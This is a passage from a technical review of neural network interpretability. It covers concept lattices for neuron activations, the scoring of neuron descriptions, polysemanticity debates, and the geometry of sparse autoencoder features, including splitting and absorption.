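One has to start from the neuron and check which inputs activate it to discover that a plural detector also responds to computer code. Finding the neurons for a given concept is a different task, and the neuron that best matches a concept may match another concept better.

### Two maps between inputs and neurons

Zhang and colleagues treat both questions with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics about tables of objects and their attributes. The objects here are inputs, the attributes are neurons, and a tick means that the neuron is active on the input. Two maps connect them:

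- f(A), for a set of inputs A, is the set of neurons that are active on every input in A.
- g(M), for a set of neurons M, is the set of inputs that activate every neuron in M. This is the activation region of M as a unit. If M is empty, g(M) contains all the inputs.

Here is an invented table of five photographs and four neurons:

| Photograph | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
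| House cat | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Zebra | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Car | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Lorry | | | ✓ | |

Someone looking for cat-family neurons computes f(tiger, house cat) and gets N1 and N4. But g(N1) also contains the car, and g(N4) also contains the zebra, so "cat" would describe neither neuron correctly. Only the unit of both neurons is active on exactly the two cats.

The two maps obey the rule

A ⊆ g(M) exactly when M ⊆ f(A).

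The proof only needs the definitions, because both sides mean that every input in A activates every neuron in M. Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a Galois connection. Enlarging A can only remove neurons from f(A), and enlarging M can only remove inputs from g(M).

Applying f to the house cat gives N1 and N4, and applying g to those neurons gives both the house cat and the tiger. No combination of these four neurons picks out the house cat without the tiger. In general, g(f(A)), the closure of A, is the smallest region containing A that any unit of these neurons can have. Setting M = f(A) in the rule shows that the closure contains A. If another region g(M) also contains A, then M ⊆ f(A). Any input that activates all of f(A) therefore activates all of M, so g(f(A)) lies inside g(M).

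A set is closed if it equals its own closure. The convex-hull theorems determine whether suitable neurons could exist, whereas closure depends on the neurons a layer actually has. Of the 32 possible sets of photographs, nine are closed:

| Closed set | Neurons active on all of it |
|---|---|
| All five photographs | none |
| Tiger, house cat, car | N1 |
| Tiger, house cat, zebra | N4 |
| Tiger, house cat | N1, N4 |
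| Tiger, zebra | N2, N4 |
| Car, lorry | N3 |
| Tiger | N1, N2, N4 |
| Car | N1, N3 |
| No photograph | all four |

These sets and their neurons, ordered by inclusion, form a concept lattice. The overlap of any two closed sets is the largest closed set inside both, and there is also a smallest closed set containing both. The smallest closed set containing the tiger and the car also contains the house cat, because the only neuron active on both, N1, is also active on the house cat. The lattice therefore describes the distinctions the neurons make, which may not match a human classification. A neuron like N1 can still be useful, because without it the closure of the two cats would include the zebra.

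The definition of f is so strict that N2 drops out of f(tigers) if even one tiger photograph out of a thousand fails to activate it. In their study of Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues therefore required a neuron to cover only 70 per cent of a concept.

### When the best unit for a concept matches another one better

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the two questions have different answers. They used SAEs trained on their dataset of overlapping clusters and computed each concept's closure from its training examples. They call a concept a parent if its closure contains another whole concept, and a child if it lies inside another concept's closure but its own closure contains no other whole concept. The hierarchy came from the regions, not the labels. The regions tended to extend outwards. The closures of inner clusters covered 92 to 95 per cent of their outer neighbours, while those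 of outer clusters covered 70 to 73 per cent of their inner neighbours.

For each concept, the team chose the unit with the highest F1 and then found the concept that best matched that unit. This second concept differed from the first for 83 per cent of parent concepts with ReLU SAEs and 80 per cent with Top-K SAEs, compared with 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of child concepts, respectively.

For example, suppose concepts A and B have 100 points each, and one unit is active on 90 points of A, 98 points of B and 10 others. Its F1 is 0.60 for A and 0.66 for B. If every other unit has a lower F1 for A, this unit is the best one for A, but anyone starting from the unit would name it after B.

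The activation table can be used to predict such mistakes. In 70 to 74 per cent of the mislabelled cases, the wrong name belonged to the concept that the closure covered most completely. The best F1 for the original concept tended to be lower when the closure covered more of this other concept. Closures became more precise when more features were active at once. With an L0 near 2, 59 per cent of concepts in ReLU SAEs and 76 per cent in Top-K SAEs shared their closure with another concept, while with an L0 near 64, about three quarters had a closure containing no other whole concept.

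The percentages come from two-dimensional artificial data and would probably differ on other data. The test also allowed only single cluster names as descriptions, while a person could describe the unit in the example as "A or B".

### Top examples, a description and a score

Researchers have no fixed list of names for describing neurons in language models, so they usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, propose a description of what these inputs have in common, and score the description. In 2023 Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated all three steps. GPT-4 described a neuron from its top passages, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some passages from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata writes that this project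 found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

A description can fit a neuron's top examples and fail on most of the other inputs that activate it. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of 100,000 photographs, and the 20 with the highest activations all show cat faces. Of the other 980, 130 show cat faces and most of the rest show cars. Another 50 photographs in the dataset show cat faces but don't activate the neuron. The description "cat face" has a precision of 1 on the top 20. Over the whole dataset, its precision is 150/1,000 or 0.15, its recall is 150/200 or 0.75, and its F1 is 0.25.

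Testing a description on a mixture of top examples and random ones can hide the problem. If a judge has to pick out the 20 top photographs from a set that also contains 20 random ones, the description "cat face" will work almost perfectly. On average, the random photographs include only 0.2 that activate the neuron, so the judge will rarely see one of the cars.

Lower activations matter for real neurons too. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's activations into ranges and looks for a description of each range. Earlier work by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas had found unrelated concepts in the highest range for 31 per cent of neurons. The share was about 85 per cent across all ranges.

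Weak activations may reflect little that the network has learned, so it would be wrong to conclude that 85 per cent of neurons are hopelessly mixed. The labels for the lowest ranges covered almost the entire dataset, and in untrained networks every range had labels of this kind. In ReLU layers, the concepts often started general, such as "building" or "sky", and became more specific as activation rose. Weak activations can still be examined, as *Curve Detectors* shows. It classified images from different parts of the range and found edges and angles at the weak end, which it interprets as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves.

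### Scores that overlook wrong labels

A useful score should fall when a description becomes much worse. Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng tested this with two sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). One check randomly removes half of a concept's correct labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other adds random wrong labels until the concept has twice as many labels as before, which imitates a description that is too broad. They found that the scores from many commonly used measures hardly changed.

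The reason is easy to see for a neuron that is active on exactly the 1,000 dog photographs in a set of 100,000:

| Measure | Correct labels | Half removed | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with the label activates the neuron more strongly than one without it, counting ties as half. Like recall, it fails the first check, because the 500 dogs that lost their label are too few among 99,000 other photographs to change it much. Precision fails the second check, and accuracy fails both because dogs are rare. F1 and correlation pass both.

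Correlation passes only if the sample is representative. If the sample were the 20 most strongly activating photographs and 20 random ones, the correlation would usually stay at 1 in the second check, because the random photographs would rarely include any of the 1,000 wrongly labeled ones. Researchers often choose such samples to save money, because a language model has to judge every example. A better compromise is to sample from the whole range of activations and weight each example by how common its part of the range is.

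### Splitting a neuron's responses

If no single description fits a neuron, one can divide the inputs that activate it into groups and describe each group separately. In 2023 Laura O'Mahony and colleagues did this for image networks. They took the images that activated a neuron most and clustered them by the activation vectors of the whole layer. Each cluster gave them a direction, a weighted combination of neurons, for one of the neuron's meanings. This works because two images can activate one neuron equally but activate hundreds of others differently. However, the number of meanings depends partly on how finely the user chooses to divide the images.

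*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits descriptions instead of activation vectors. One language-model agent lists every pattern it finds in the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. A second agent breaks the list into single conditions, which the system groups by meaning. A third rewrites each group's description several times, using the description's score as feedback. The system found on average 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the tested layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in those of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama.

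This is good evidence that feedback improves descriptions but weaker evidence about how many meanings a neuron has. The main comparison is between the system with and without rewriting, and rewriting can't change the number of groups. The first agent also keeps every plausible pattern by design, which tends to raise the number. One of the paper's examples separates causes from the use of prepositions, but another reader might combine them, since "from" and "through" often introduce causes. Applying the same procedure to random directions would show how many "meanings" it finds where there may be none.

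A single description of a neuron can also score highly even when the neuron responds to different kinds of text. *DUNE* (2026) splits three neurons of a small Gemma model into 19 to 24 subunits each. One of the three responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet the automatic score for its description was 0.93.

### One shape or two objects

Cammarata's argument about the cat-and-car neuron is about how to get from example images to a description. Someone who describes the top images with nouns will say "cats and cars". thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a blog post about the essay, quotes a question that Cammarata often finds helpful: how would you describe the neuron without using groups of nouns? He writes that he saw the V shape almost at once when he first wondered what one thing the neuron might detect, and he claims that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons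 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* had already noted in 2017 that when neurons in this layer react to several concepts, the concepts usually look alike.

Similar cases occur in language models. Cammarata describes a neuron that was mostly active on "pr" but also on strings of encoded web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words in them. The neuron had seemed to respond to a mixture because he couldn't read the code. An observer can also expect distinctions that a neuron doesn't make. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, 67.3 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons that detect a particular word respond to it regardless of its sense, and only 0.1 per cent are selective for one sense.

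For most of the remaining mixtures, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related responses as it learns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition, by contrast, would combine unrelated things because they rarely occur together. When he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but the combinations were no more arbitrary.

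These results seriously challenge the older interpretation, but they depend on what counts as one meaning. Zhang and colleagues reply that polysemanticity is relative to a vocabulary. Their reply can't settle the matter alone, because any activation region becomes a single concept if someone invents a word for it. In the table of photographs, a word for "tiger, house cat or car" would make N1 monosemantic by definition. The history from "iy" to "do it yourself" explains why one neuron has both responses, but it doesn't give them a common property.

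The choice of criterion also affects the percentages. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7 per cent have two related functions. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron whose poles each have one function can still have two unrelated functions. He says the numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. The network hasn't changed, so the rise from 1.7 per cent must come from better tools or a different standard.

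### What would decide between them

The most informative images for the cat-and-car neuron show the shape without the objects or the objects without the shape. If the neuron detects only the contour, it should respond to any pointed object and ignore a cat or car without that contour. If it detects the objects, the reverse should happen. So far, responses to pool tables and flames support the contour description, while responses to fur and whiskers support the object description. Both could be partly right if the contour produces some activation and fur adds more. Testing this would require comparing the strength of the responses, not just checking whether the neuron is active. Cammarata may have moved toward this combined view. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects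 cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

To compare "pointed contour" and "cat or car" fairly, one could also score both descriptions on the same random sample of images, including images that activate the neuron only weakly. People would write both descriptions before seeing the sample, because someone who has seen every exception can always adjust a description to fit.

A resourceful observer may find a theme in almost any set of examples, so the test also needs a control. If people who don't know where the examples come from find one theme for 90 per cent of neurons and 85 per cent of random directions, the 90 per cent is little evidence that neurons are special. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, includes such random-direction baselines. It also tests whether descriptions can predict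 activations and guide the writing of new inputs, and it concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Cammarata is one of the five researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Another approach is to describe a neuron's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active omits this shared word. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. These results support the view that a neuron can have one effect across inputs that seem arbitrary. But the test concerns what a neuron adds in a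 single case, so neurons may still respond to unrelated inputs, and a description of a neuron's effect may not predict which inputs will produce it.

Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Even strong results on all these tests would not remove that worry. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If a second response accounts for 1 per cent of the inputs that activate a neuron, a description that omits it can still have an F1 of 0.995. A researcher who examines 100 randomly chosen activating inputs has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it.

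## Sparse autoencoder features as replacements for neurons

If a layer's neurons each respond to several things, researchers can describe the layer with SAE features instead, in the hope that each feature will follow one concept. An SAE doesn't change the activation vectors, so it can't make an inseparable concept separable. It does provide many more boundaries to choose from, and allows only a few features to be active on each input.

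### More boundaries, few active features

A layer of 768 neurons has 768 axes. An SAE sixteen times as wide has 12,288 features, each with its own encoder direction and threshold, which together define a boundary. With so many boundaries, one may well match a concept that no neuron separates. But training selects boundaries because they help to rebuild the activation vectors from a few features, and its loss has no term for human concepts.

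A ReLU feature's activation region is a half-space whatever the other features do. The same holds for JumpReLU, a variant that sets every score below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a Top-K SAE, competing features cut pieces out of the half-space. Zhang and colleagues give an example on a line, with k = 2 and the scores 1, x + 2 and 2 − x:

| x | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Score of feature 3 | Active features |
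|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Feature 1 has the same score everywhere, so with ReLU it would be active on the whole line. In the Top-K SAE it is active only below −1 and above 1. No ReLU feature can have this pattern, because any ReLU feature that is active at both −2 and 2 is also active at 0.

Competition between features can improve or worsen a feature's match with a concept. Suppose a feature has a positive score on all 100 tiger photographs in a collection and on 100 other photographs, which gives it an F1 of 0.67. If other features push it out of the top k on 10 of the tiger photographs and 80 of the others, it misses 10 tigers but has only 20 false positives left, and its F1 rises to 0.86. If they instead push it out on 80 of the tiger photographs and 10 of the others, its F1 drops to 0.19.

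### What each design assumes about concepts

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that an SAE can give a concept its own feature only if the region where a feature is active can match the concept's shape. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs therefore work best when a flat boundary separates each concept from everything else. A Top-K SAE suits concepts that differ in direction. If its encoder has no biases, doubling an activation vector doubles every feature's score and leaves their order unchanged, so the same features stay active. Such an SAE can't have one feature for "warm" and another for "hot" if the two differ only in how far they lie along one direction.

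One test of this used six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. A line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie within the convex hull of the outer ones. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster and no more than 0.5 for an inner one. A half-space containing an inner cluster and two others would score 0.5, but a better-placed one could contain only one other cluster and score 0.67. The geometry therefore explains most of the shortfall, and training explains the rest. The shortfall could not be detected from the reconstruction error, which was similar for all the SAEs.

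A second test used five clusters in 128 dimensions. The clusters had the same total variance, but one spread over 6 dimensions and another over 126. Top-K SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. The other SAEs used more features for clusters that occupied more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE for both situations, which they call SpaDE. Each feature has a prototype, a point in activation space, and its score is

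−λ × (squared distance from the input to the prototype).

The SAE subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the activations add up to 1. Suppose the prototypes lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and λ is 1. For an input at 0.2, the scores are −0.04, −0.64 and −7.84. Subtracting −0.84 from each gives 0.8, 0.2 and −7, so the activations are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Only prototypes near the input become active, and how many do so can vary between inputs.

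SpaDE had one feature that identified the outer cluster with an F1 of 1 and another that did the same for the inner cluster, which is unsurprising because it was designed for such data. In a more informative test on ten classes of photographs, its best features matched every class better than those of the other SAEs, and matched four classes perfectly. But all of these tests used mutually exclusive concepts, and it is less clear that closeness to a prototype would work for overlapping ones. SpaDE also sometimes divided one cluster among several groups of features.

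### What an SAE can write

The regions depend on the encoder, but Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, look at the decoder. Apart from a constant, a standard SAE rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of decoder directions with nonnegative weights. The possible sums form a cone. If the decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), the cone is the 45-degree wedge between them. It doesn't include (0, 1), which is 1.41 times the second direction minus the first and so needs a negative weight. As *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes, building every vector from fixed directions assumes that concepts are directions, which is awkward for concepts that form a curve.

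Rocchi and colleagues use cones to compare SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict a list of labelled concepts before predicting anything else. They argue that if an SAE has found something meaningful, its cone should contain the directions of these labelled concepts, or come close to them.

This test would be far too easy for a wide SAE without a further condition. Cover's count of labellings also shows that if there are several times as many random directions as dimensions, the directions almost never all lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. When they don't, their cone is the whole space and contains every concept. Rocchi and colleagues therefore require a combination of only a few features, and they report that agreement is best at an intermediate level of sparsity.

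Even a good result would not show that the features are active on the right inputs. A decoder direction can point towards "tiger" while the encoder's threshold leaves the feature inactive on half the tiger inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare sets of inputs instead.

### Photographs and reviews

Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and Top-K SAEs on vectors from two real datasets. The vision model DINOv3 turned photographs from Imagenette's ten classes into vectors with 768 entries, and an OpenAI model turned Yelp sentences, rated from one to five stars, into vectors with 1,536 entries. The SAEs had 2 to 128 times as many features as the vectors had entries. For each of the 15 concepts (the ten classes and five ratings), the team ranked the features by F1, combined the best ones into units of up to 20 features, and measured each unit's F1 on test data.

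In a ReLU SAE sixteen times as wide as the vectors, the best single feature for "tench", a freshwater fish, had an F1 of 0.446, while a unit of five features had an F1 of 0.768. For sentences from one-star reviews, using three features raised the F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590.

The best size for a unit depended mainly on L0, the number of features active per input. When L0 was low, adding a second feature usually lowered F1. Sparse features may cover different parts of a concept. If one is active when an angler holds the tench and another when it lies on grass, hardly any photograph activates both. At intermediate L0, F1 often rose at first, as additional features removed false positives, and then fell as the unit missed too many real examples. At high L0, each feature's region was so broad that the unit needed many features to exclude other concepts, and F1 rose slowly. The rank correlation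 between L0 and the best unit size averaged between 0.76 and 0.82.

Width mattered less. At a similar L0, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need smaller units, with a rank correlation of −0.68 for the photographs. The correlation for the reviews was −0.40, which is weak evidence because the standard deviation was 0.70. For Top-K SAEs, width made almost no difference.

With ReLU SAEs, a unit of several features gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts. Across all the SAEs of both kinds, however, a single Top-K feature gave the best score for 12 of the 15. For the tench, one such feature scored 0.98, while the best ReLU result was 0.87. This fits the geometry, because competing features give a Top-K feature boundaries that a ReLU SAE needs extra features to form. A single Top-K feature can therefore be more complex than it looks, since thousands of competing features help shape its region.

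The team then trained the SAEs without any photographs of tench. The best combination of Top-K features still detected tench with an F1 of 0.80, and the best ReLU unit reached 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. Features learned from other classes can therefore detect much of a concept absent from the training data, so a fairly good match doesn't prove that the SAE has learned the concept.

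The classes were also harder to identify from the SAE features than from the original vectors. On Imagenette, linear classifiers on the original vectors reached an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best combinations of Top-K features and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison favours the classifiers, because the team fitted them to the labels and scored them on the same photographs. Still, a linear classifier may work better for a researcher who already knows which concept to look for, while an SAE is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has listed.

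### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a wider SAE on the same vectors, several narrow features often take the place of a broad one. Zhang and colleagues define this "feature splitting" as a relation between activation regions:

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with almost no overlap between the parts.

The parts should overlap little because an input in two of them would activate two features and so increase the sparsity penalty. This can be true only of the data, because in activation space itself two half-spaces always overlap unless they face in exactly opposite directions.

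"Feature absorption" occurs when the feature for a broad concept is inactive on some examples of a narrower concept within it, and another feature activates instead. For example, a feature for tokens that start with "s" may be inactive on some tokens that start with "st". Someone who interprets the broad feature as "starts with s" will then find unexplained exceptions.

The sparsity penalty can reward such gaps. Suppose a first letter "s" adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and a second letter "t" adds (0, 1), so that "sun" has the vector (1, 0) and "stone" has (1, 1). An SAE could use these two directions as its features, or it could replace the second with (0.71, 0.71):

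| | Activations for "sun" | Activations for "stone" | Total activation for "stone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Features (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the two vectors perfectly, and a ReLU encoder can compute either set of activations. Training leads to the second SAE because its total activation is lower. In that SAE, the feature for "s" is inactive on "stone".

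If the data also contain words like "atom", whose second letter is "t" but whose first is not "s", the second SAE cannot reconstruct them exactly. The vector for "atom" includes (0, 1) without (1, 0), and (0, 1) lies outside the cone of (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The incentive for absorption is therefore strongest when one feature never occurs without the other.

### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

A linear probe identified the first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors with 95.8 per cent accuracy, so the model does represent first letters, but only 5 per cent of the SAE features' regions on the same vectors fitted their letter. The most common kind of region contained nearly the whole letter, with a median recall of 0.97, but was 2.7 times as large as the letter. The share that fitted was still 5 per cent when Zhang and colleagues chose the feature with the highest F1 for each letter instead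 of the smallest one that covered 70 per cent of it.

They also tested whether the regions preserve relations between concepts. They collected 1,614 pairs in which one concept contains the other, such as "st" within "s" or weekdays within words for time, and looked for each pair in all 36 SAEs. A region counted as lying inside another if at least 70 per cent of its tokens lay inside the other region.

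| Result for the 58,104 cases | Share |
|---|---|
| The narrow concept's region lies inside the broad concept's region | 0.8% |
| Both concepts have practically the same region | 39.4% |
| Neither region lies inside the other | 29.3% |
| No suitable feature covers the broad concept | 30.1% |
| The order is reversed | 0.4% |

The SAEs are more orderly than the figure of 0.8 per cent suggests. When the broad concept had a region, the narrow concept's tokens lay inside it in 78 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of pair. The nesting usually failed because the narrow concept had no feature of its own, so the smallest feature covering its tokens was a broad one. In one SAE, the smallest feature covering the tokens that start with "tw" was one that is active when a "w" appears near the start. Only 6 per cent of that feature's tokens were in the region for "t".

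Chance does not explain such cases. With real two-letter beginnings, neither region lay inside the other in 27 per cent of cases. When the team replaced the beginnings with random sets of the same size from the same letter, this fell to 1.4 per cent. Weekdays and months showed the same pattern as spelling. They often had their own features, but these tended to lie outside the region for words about time.

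The SAEs did contain some hierarchies. For example, features for Reuters and CNN were included in a feature for news media. In 70 per cent of such pairs, the smaller feature passed a test of whether it was a special case of the larger one when the larger was active on less than 1 per cent of tokens, but only 3 per cent passed when the larger was active on more than 10 per cent. Most of the pairs were in the second group.

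Absorption was less tidy than in the example with "sun" and "stone". In one Top-K SAE, the main feature for "s" missed 682 test tokens that start with the letter, and a single other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature was active on words with "st" near the beginning or middle, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56 per cent of its tokens began with "s". Across the SAEs, about half of the tokens that activated absorbing features did not start with the absorbed letter.

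Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two of the SAE's own concepts, in which the SAE uses the more specific one. In their data, 99.99 per cent of the 7,067 absorbing features neither contained the main feature for the letter nor lay inside it. The test partly guarantees this result, because a feature counts as absorbing only if it is active where the main one is not. The large share of tokens from outside the letter is better evidence for their view.

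In Top-K SAEs, absorption happens largely because other features outrank the main feature for a letter and keep it inactive. With k = 20, the main feature still had a positive score on 85 to 96 per cent of the tokens where only a narrower feature was active, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random feature. With 65,000 features and an L0 of 40, the main feature was active in 41 per cent of cases where a narrower feature for the same letter was active. At an L0 of 160, the share was 91 per cent, so the narrower features were mostly nested within the main one. At 640, it was 99 per cent, but the main feature was also active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. The same model can therefore appear to have absorbed, nested or polysemantic features, depending on the L0 the researcher chooses.

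### SAEs trained on random networks

An SAE produces features for any set of vectors, even those from an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained Top-K SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, the team gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

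For each SAE, a large Llama model described 100 randomly chosen features from the text that activated them. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Several measures of how well the SAE rebuilds the vectors were also similar for trained and random weights.

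The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can find features for single words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens, which is zero if all the activation is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, because features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The features of trained and random networks therefore differ in a way that the standard scores don't measure.

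Defenders of SAEs can accept these results and keep most of their claims. A random network passes on the sparse structure of its input, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may describe this simple computation faithfully. Bricken and colleagues, however, found a clear difference in scores between trained and random versions of a one-layer model, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is a special case, because a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, whereas most concepts in language are rare. Their results are a serious objection to using a high description score as proof that an SAE has found something the network learned.

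### Whether the features belong to the network

Hindupur and colleagues cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, among others, in which SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting weights learned very different features. If these features were the network's own basic parts, repeated training should find the same ones. Hindupur and colleagues connect this with a finding by Patrick Leask and colleagues that SAE features are not canonical, meaning they don't form a single correct list of units. Rocchi and colleagues add that small changes in width or sparsity can also produce different features with a similar reconstruction error.

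Two SAEs can learn different features that are all genuine. Suppose a layer had 100,000 genuine, equally useful features, and each SAE had room for 30,000. Two SAEs that picked theirs at random would share only about 30 per cent of their features. This explanation is weaker if some features matter much more than others, because every SAE should then find the important ones. It also can't explain why changing L0 turns the same letter's feature from a narrow detector into one that covers nine letters.

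Mathematics can say when a sparse description is unique. Suppose the true directions are known and have length 1, and let μ be the largest overlap between any two of them, meaning the size of their dot product. If two different combinations of at most k features gave the same activation vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Take the direction with the largest coefficient in that combination. The others must cancel it, but each can cancel at most a share μ of it, so (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1. The description is therefore unique whenever

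k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

For the five features on a pentagon, μ is 0.809, so the formula guarantees a unique description only when a single feature is active. This is consistent with the earlier collision, in which two active features produced the same vector as a third alone. If μ is 0.1, the guarantee holds for up to five active features.

Large SAEs are far outside this range. With 40 active features, μ would have to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically overlap by 0.021, and the largest overlap among thousands of directions is much greater. The formula covers the worst case, so most combinations of features may still have a unique description when μ is above the limit, but some may not.

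An SAE also has to learn the directions, which is harder. In the example with "sun" and "stone", the true directions are orthogonal and the description in terms of them is unique, yet the wrong pair scores better in training. Hindupur and colleagues compare this problem to earlier research on autoencoders. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed that no method is guaranteed to recover the true variables behind a dataset without assumptions about how they produce the data. For SAEs, it would help to assume that features are rare, overlap little and often occur without one another.

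When researchers create the features themselves, they can check whether an SAE finds them. In the small networks that Longon and colleagues studied, where the features were known, SAE features matched across networks much better than neurons did. This is the best evidence that SAEs can recover real features that are hard to see in individual neurons. Language is a harder case for SAEs because so many of its concepts contain others, as "animal" contains "tiger".

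For a large model, the more direct test is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected from the feature's description. By this standard, SAE features have no clear advantage so far. In the verb-form circuits of Llama 3.1 8B, native neurons did as well as SAE features once Arora and colleagues selected the neurons with a better method. Hindupur and colleagues also cite studies in which prompting a model controlled its output better than changing SAE features did. They attribute this to the SAEs' assumptions not fitting the data, and suggest that better-designed SAEs could do better. SpaDE's results on photographs give that some support, but they measure how well features match labelled classes, not whether the vision model uses them.

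## Concepts that are not single directions

Neurons, probes and most SAE features describe a concept by a direction and a cutoff. This works only if the concept has a suitable shape in activation space. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to lie on a curve, and even an ordinary class of photographs might occupy a region with holes or separate pieces.

### How convex are the regions in trained networks?

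The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts form convex regions in human mental spaces, so that anything between two examples of a concept is also an example. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023), Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues tested whether classes in neural networks have this property. They defined each class by the network's own predictions instead of the true labels. If a network had not yet learned the classes, they fitted a linear classifier to its last layer.

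One score uses pairs of inputs that the network assigns to the same class. It counts how often the rest of the network still predicts that class when run from ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two activation vectors. The other score allows for data on a curved surface. It uses a graph that links every activation vector to its ten nearest neighbours, and counts how many of the intermediate vectors on the shortest path between two members of a class belong to that class.

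The team tested networks for photographs, speech, text, wrist movements and images of blood cells. Convexity was well above the level for random labels throughout, and it generally rose after fine-tuning (further training on the classes in question). Convexity scores are not directly comparable across kinds of data because they depend on the number of classes and examples.

In the last layer, the straight-line score has to be perfect. The network predicts class k wherever the score of k is higher than that of every other class j, that is, where

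(wₖ − wⱼ)·x + bₖ − bⱼ > 0 for every j.

Comparing a class with one other class gives a half-space, so with 1,000 classes each class region is the intersection of 999 half-spaces. High scores in earlier layers are more informative, because the nonlinear layers that follow could have produced regions of almost any shape. The shortest-path score stayed below 100 per cent even in the last layer, in some cases well below.

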